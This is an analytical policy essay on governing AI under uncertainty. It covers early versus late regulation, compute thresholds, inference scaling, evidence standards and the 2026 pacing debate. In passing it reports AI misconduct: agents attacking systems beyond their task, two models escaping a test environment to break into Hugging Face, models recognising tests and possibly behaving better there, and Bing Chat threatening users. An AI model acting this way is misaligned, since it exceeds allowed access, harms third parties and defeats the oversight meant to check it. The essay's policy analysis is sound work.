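Croy objects that flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how common and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy concludes that developers should pursue some correctable options, but not every technology needs to be correctable. He adds that for most technologies, what people know falls between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, people in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car far better than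 people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

Croy is right that Collingridge's advice needs some foresight. But a government can roughly estimate how much damage AI might do, and how fast, without knowing which invention will cause it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, whereas Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies becoming entrenched. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

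The first edition of their report shows how quickly evidence can age. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and his colleagues finished writing it on 5 December 2024. Before they published it in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for its reasoning model o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note telling readers that AI had become more capable since the experts finished their assessment.

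### When is it worth acting early?

A simple model with invented numbers helps show what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. A rule costs $10 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous invention arrives, which would do $100 billion of harm. A rule made now prevents a share *e* of that harm, which may be small because the rule may not fit the invention. A rule made after the invention arrives prevents a share *s*.

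The government pays for the early rule whether or not the invention arrives, so its expected cost is

10 + 0.2 · 100 · (1 − e) = 30 − 20e

It pays for the late rule only if the invention arrives:

0.2 · [10 + 100 · (1 − s)] = 22 − 20s

Acting early is therefore cheaper only if *e* exceeds *s* by more than 0.4. The expected cost with no rule is 20, so the early rule must also prevent more than half the harm to be better than doing nothing.

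Unpredictability lowers *e*, the share of harm a rule is expected to prevent. Suppose a rule prevents 80 percent of the harm if lawmakers guess the right kind of invention, and none otherwise. If they are certain to be right, *e* is 0.8, but if they have a one in four chance, *e* is only 0.2. For instance, a rule in early 2024 that covered only pretraining would have missed most of what made reasoning models more capable.

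Faster harm lowers *s*. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and then stops 90 percent of the remaining harm. If the harm builds up evenly over five years, the law prevents 63 percent of it, and waiting is the better choice no matter how good the early rule is. If the harm builds up over two years, the law prevents about 22 percent. Entrenchment also lowers *s*. If people could not undo half of the harmful uses, the law in the five-year case would prevent about 32 percent of the harm.

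Neither kind of rule works well when an invention is hard to foresee and quick to do harm. With *e* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.22, the loss is 26 from acting early, about 17.5 from waiting, and 20 from doing nothing. Waiting is the best of the three, but only slightly better than doing nothing.

The size of the possible harm also matters. If a rule costs *C* and an invention with probability *p* does harm *H*, acting early is cheaper than waiting when

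e − s > C · (1 − p) / (p · H)

If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the required margin falls from 0.4 to 0.04. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have good reason to favour early rules, even if they agree with everybody else about how badly such rules fit. The margin rises if an early rule costs more than it seems to, and part of its cost is the inventions that never appear, which nobody can count. Gans (2024), an economic study of how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

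A government can also take small steps now to make a later rule work better, such as requiring companies to report accidents or drafting emergency powers. Suppose these steps cost 1 and raise *s* from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Choice | Expected cost | Result if *e* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rule now | 30 − 20e | 24 |
| Make no rule | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, with *s* at 0.4 | 22 − 20s | 14 |
| Prepare now and make the rule later, with *s* at 0.7 | 23 − 20s | 9 |

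With these numbers, preparing is worthwhile if it raises *s* by more than 0.05. Lawmakers can prepare without guessing what the invention will be. But preparing does little good if the harm comes all at once, because even a well-prepared government would then act too late.

### Learning before adopting

Governments can also slow the adoption of a technology while they learn whether it is dangerous. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analysed this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

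Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. If the initial probability is *μ₀* and a flaw that exists shows itself at rate *λ* a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts at 20 percent, with an average wait of 20 years before a disaster. After 20 quiet years, the probability is about 8 percent. A sector should switch when

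yearly gain from switching > μ · λ · η · loss if stuck

where *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the last term is the total future value of what it would then lose.

In the example, half the sectors cannot switch back, and the yearly damage if the new technology goes wrong ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. By the formula, the safest sectors should switch earlier in the second case, after about 9 years instead of 18. But the most dangerous sectors should wait longer, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

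Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by letting companies in low-damage sectors choose whether to adopt it and barring the others until the risk has fallen. To do this, the government has to predict where the harm would be worst, but not how it would happen.

How far these results apply to AI depends on several assumptions, including that people learn about the danger over time even if few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people instead learn mostly from use, they learn little by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might be better.

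The model also has one technology with one possible flaw, so each quiet year lowers the probability of danger. With AI, a new invention can bring a new danger. Ten quiet years would lower the probability in the example from 20 to 13 percent, but a new invention could raise it back to 20. This strengthens the case for caution with each new system and makes it less likely that a long delay would show whether AI is safe.

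The surprising result about growth holds only when the damage is large compared with the benefits. When the damage is relatively small, faster growth means that people should adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that their parameter values are highly uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations.

### How much evidence should governments require?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements. Members of Congress had told Newsom there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment company Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood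 how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took the milder position that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof can keep governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms, such as subtle social bias, are also much harder to measure than others, so a government that acts only on measured harms will neglect them.

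A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if each launch had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5 percent of the time.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation, and point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that their article did not disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because the tobacco industry cast doubt on evidence that scientists already had, while there is little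 direct evidence of catastrophic harm from AI.

Their best argument is that ignorance is a reason to require companies to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for this and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could do much more. In the model, this is the option of preparing now. Much of the other side could accept it, since Bommasani and his sixteen colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring. They didn't say what regulators should do about them, though. The two sides disagree mainly about costly rules that restrict what companies may build.

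Newsom asked for expert advice when he vetoed the bill, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues. They take no position on any particular bill, but they argue that evidence should include predictions, simulations, deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses and the history of other technologies, as well as harms that people have already observed. They recommend that governments protect employees who report problems, collect reports of accidents, and require companies to publish more about their systems.

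Bommasani and colleagues also warn that early choices are hard to reverse, citing the early design of the internet. This is Collingridge's point about entrenchment, and it supports acting early on how companies build AI. But it applies equally to early rules, so they recommend that governments be able to revise rules and even replace the measures on which those rules are based.

### The 2026 debate on pacing

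In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to ask for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

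Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggested laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

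Pacing could make late rules more effective. In the earlier example, a law that took 18 months prevented only about 22 percent of harm that built up over two years. If pacing stretched those two years to four, the same law would prevent about 56 percent, and the expected loss from waiting would fall from 17.5 to 10.75. Pacing would then be worthwhile if the loss from delaying AI's benefits were less than 6.75. But if one company slows down and its competitors don't, the harm may build up as fast as before, so the second and third steps matter more than the first, though they are harder to achieve.

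Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Acemoglu and Lensman are wrong to assume that time alone brings knowledge, since researchers also need systems capable enough to misbehave in informative ways. He believes that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. That depends on whether lessons from today's models still apply to their successors, and an unexpected invention could make those lessons out of date.

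Other people doubt the danger or the motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that AI able to design its own successors could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said that big companies were joining a "hype train". Anthropic's evidence was that AI was writing more of its code, but another critic, Giansiracusa, thought this showed only that the technology was useful. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show that the companies will lose control.

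In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries more than Amodei does, calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He argues that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race. Anthropic also has money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially filed a draft of the papers needed to sell shares to the public.

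The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei, but the US and Chinese governments did not. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

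Britain has asked for an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what it should ensure:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
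- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

None of these names a particular invention, so the agreement could apply to a system nobody has thought of yet. But the agreement would be weak if the United States stayed out. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

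Burnham is calling for global action on AI based on a forecast that the AI Security Institute itself considers uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute said that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but that this remained "highly uncertain". The institute also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Whether the letter justifies acting now depends on whether governments should wait for strong evidence of danger or require strong evidence of safety.

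The G20's leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of the tasks AI can complete will grow about tenfold in the year between Burnham's announcement and that meeting. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

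## Which AI rules still work after an unexpected invention?

Any standards that governments agree on will have to cover inventions that nobody has described yet. The European Union has already faced this problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use into classes such as unacceptable, high and limited risk. A program that scores credit applications, for example, is high-risk because of the decisions it affects.

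Rules that sort AI systems by use still work well when someone invents a new method. A credit-scoring program is subject to the same requirements whether it runs on an old statistical formula or a neural network invented next year. The rules work badly for systems with no particular use, such as ChatGPT, which appeared about a year and a half after the proposal and can write a cover letter, mark an exam or look for flaws in software.

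The member states' governments and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on "general-purpose AI models" before the law was published in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and the most powerful general-purpose models to a jet engine that other people can build into civilian or military machines. Regulators cannot know what such a model will be built into, so they judge it by its power and reach. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and summarise its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also deal with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

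This late addition has taken effect ahead of the rules for high-risk systems, which were in the original 2021 proposal. Its duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, fine companies and order them to withdraw a model, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The high-risk rules will start only in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

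The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament notes that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.

The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Companies can instead sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing gives them less legal protection, because only companies that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the law. But a code is probably quicker to write and revise than a standard, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

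The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers had left these systems out of the original list of banned practices, and any such list will miss some uses. The new ban is better designed than a simple list because, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it also covers companies that sell a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It can therefore apply to a general image generator whose maker never intended this use.

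### Why regulators count operations

The EU uses a compute threshold to decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Legal duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires AI companies to be more open about safety, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP together with a company's revenue.

The reasoning behind compute thresholds is that models have gained abilities fairly predictably as developers used more compute, and that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the most capable models. A threshold can therefore cover a handful of models and exempt the rest of the industry. Lawmakers also don't need to guess which dangerous abilities will appear, and a company can calculate a training run's compute before it starts.

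According to *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took at least about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. An Austrian regulator estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

### How reasoning models weakened the thresholds

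Reasoning models gain much of their ability from compute that developers spend after pretraining, including inference, the compute used to run a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

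A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 · 4 = 26.8), but it would still legally count as a small model.

Few users could afford extra inference on every question. But someone who needs good answers to only a few questions, such as how to make a weapon, could pay for 100,000 times the usual amount of inference on those.

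Developers had also stopped relying on ever larger pretraining runs. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, but it used less. California's 10^26 FLOP threshold alone would also miss most of the 2026 Claude models, which stayed below it.

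The main limit on Ord's argument is that extra inference eventually stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this on benchmark results. In every period he studied, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude).

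This agrees with Ord's rule, since 1/1.4 is about 0.7. The two disagree only about how far the exchange can go. One of Ruiloba Portilla's examples is more favourable to Ord. To reach the same score on a set of science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The ratio is 14 rather than 25.

He concludes that thresholds are still viable. He wrote the study on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for much stricter thresholds. His data do support a weaker version of Ord's worry, because a model just below the EU's threshold could match one several times above it if its users used enough compute for inference. The number of tokens that models can use productively has also grown over time on most of the benchmarks, so the limit on how far inference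 can make up for less training is rising.

Companies can also use inference during training. They use a compute-intensive reasoning process to produce good answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a world champion. Nobody knows how well the method works for language models. But Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year, so the answers to train on are getting much cheaper.

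This compute does count towards the EU's threshold. But in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of his argument, Ord (2025) points out that the threshold brings oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could keep a much stronger model for its own research without any regulator knowing.

### What regulators have changed

The EU and California have kept their training-compute thresholds, and Ord has become less critical of them. In his first paper, he wrote that inference threatened to break the whole approach. In the revised version, he thinks this is no reason to abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, describes a similar position emerging among researchers and treats thresholds as a useful first filter that is not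 enough on its own.

The EU has the most room to adapt. The Code of Practice requires developers to consider inference when they assess a model, and the law lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office's enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. California's regulators would need a new law to designate models by their abilities. But SB 53 uses its threshold to identify companies, so it still covers a company with one training run above 10^26 FLOP if that company trains its other models with less.

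Counting inference toward the threshold would change what the law regulates, because the same model could fall above or below the line depending on how somebody used it that day. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and would blur the clear line that made thresholds attractive. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary".

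### What would break the alternatives

Each of the main alternatives to compute thresholds depends on a different trigger, so a different kind of invention would defeat it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | An ability that shows up in tests | A dangerous ability that nobody tests for |
| Duties on companies | A company's size or role | A cheap method that lets small groups build dangerous systems |
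| Incident reporting | An accident or near miss | A system whose first accident is a catastrophe |
| A limit on loss | How well a model predicts text | Large gains from outside pretraining |

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a certain ability, its developer will add certain safeguards or stop. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models reach specified levels of ability and risk. Such a rule would have covered reasoning models, because it applies to a dangerous ability however the model acquired it.

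But somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the level. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that after METR investigated the company in November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions. A vague threshold is easy to dispute when the company that wrote it also holds the evidence and decides what to publish.

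Promises that depend on how a model behaves may also fail because the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers at METR compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If models behave better when they recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues warn they may, the condition in the promise might never be met.

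Duties on companies are more likely to still work after an unexpected invention, because a company can be responsible for its risks whatever it invents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must name who owns each risk, who supports and monitors its management, who oversees it and who checks that the controls work. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and compute, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). None of these duties mentions a type of model. They could also cover powerful systems that a company uses only internally, which the EU's market-based rules miss.

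The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September takes a similar approach. It has four layers: controls on models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they set deadlines of the end of 2026 for the internal team and auditor, and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards. But Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. A company with all four layers can also still release a dangerous model if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

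Company duties are also based on the assumption that only large companies can build dangerous systems. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching the ability from a $100 million training run today will cost about $1.2 million in four years. A group that can afford that may have no board, revenue or known address.

Incident reporting needs the least foresight of any AI rule, since people report what went wrong after it has happened. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The following month, the EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers, along with channels for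 complaints and whistleblowers. Companies do sometimes report voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but the OpenAI case shows that governments need a legal right to such reports.

### A limit on loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on loss, which developers already track, along with other measures. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

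A limit on loss would catch some inventions that a compute threshold misses. If somebody finds a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, a model can stay below the compute threshold and still reach the loss limit. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

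Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself in OpenAI's post:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all written reasoning.
- Nobody knows how low the floor is.

Comparison is the easiest to fix. Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and another has 0.90 with tokens that average five. Dividing by the length of the token (and by ln 2, to convert to bits) gives

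0.80 / (4 · ln 2) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte

0.90 / (5 · ln 2) ≈ 0.26 bits per byte

so the model that looks worse is actually the better predictor. Microsoft has suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. It has already published a loss of 0.819 for its own base model, which was directly comparable only because OpenAI lent it the test text and both companies split text in the same way.

It is hard to decide how far apart to set the limits on loss because the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach, is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38 percent of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only 17 percent if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. If so, each step between equally spaced limits would allow a larger gain in ability as models became more capable.

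Ignoring reasoning is the most serious weakness of a limit on loss, because this failure has already happened. Such a limit would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as practically the same model. Anthropic prefers tests of ability, which would have shown the difference, but these cover only abilities that somebody has thought to measure. An agreement could use both, since each would catch something the other misses. Both could still miss an invention that came after pretraining and produced an ability nobody tests.

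### Limiting compute or holding back ideas

Some proposals go further and try to control how fast AI advances. MIRI proposes an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and ban post-training above 10^23. The separate limit on post-training would make it harder to get around the main limit by improving a model through post-training, as developers did with reasoning models.

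A cap on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. In its proposal, MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in a little over four years would produce the same ability as a run of 10^26 FLOP today. The proposal would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, which MIRI concedes is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

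Forethought argues that the cap would hold better than this if large efficiency gains require a lot of compute. It cites figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 while compute grew, but only 155 times as efficient with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their estimates, but much of the gain still disappears at small scale. If the slower rate applies, the cap would hold for about seven years, and governments would have less reason to ban research.

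The same argument counts against the opposite policy. A proposal called AI 2040 would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Suppose an undiscovered method doubles efficiency at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did over its predecessor. At 10^32 FLOP, it would improve efficiency nearly 100-fold. Researchers could easily overlook the method when it only doubles efficiency, but they would be unlikely to miss a gain that large.

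The evidence that progress is slow at fixed compute is disputed, though. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, objects that Gundlach and colleagues removed only six techniques in their ablations and left out many that recent Chinese models use. The NanoGPT speedrun also shows fast progress at small scale, with a 33-fold speed-up in roughly two years on standardised hardware. Muon, a way of adjusting weights invented by contestants, was later used to train Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model. People working under a compute cap could similarly find ideas that matter for models trained with far more compute.

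The table shows how long MIRI's cap would take to reach the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP today, if each measured rate of progress continued.

| Source of the rate | Improvement per year | Years until the cap matches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's small models | 1.57 times | 10 |
| Forethought's figure for fixed compute | 1.9 times | 7 |
| MIRI's assumption | 3 times | 4 |
| The NanoGPT speedrun | About 5.7 times | 2.6 |

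The speedrun's rate is probably too high for this purpose. The Decoder reports that the speedrun measures time, and contestants save time partly by using the chips better, which doesn't reduce the operations a cap would count. Contestants also train a model with only 124 million weights, according to 4o4-ai's *evidence on ai r d progress from nanogpt*. But the lower rates could be too low, because they come from years when people did nearly all the research and had little reason to look for improvements that work only at small scale. A cap would give researchers that reason. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training text helps small runs but harms large ones, so researchers under a cap would keep some methods that the largest companies discard.

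Forethought also acknowledges that nobody has shown whether the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models depends on scale the way pretraining does. It probably does to some extent, because small models succeed so rarely that there is little for the training to reward.

A cap on compute looks more durable than a ban on ideas and is much easier to enforce, but no fixed cap would last. Governments could measure every year how much compute it takes to match the same older model, and lower the cap accordingly. They would only need to know how fast methods were improving, and wouldn't have to predict the next one.
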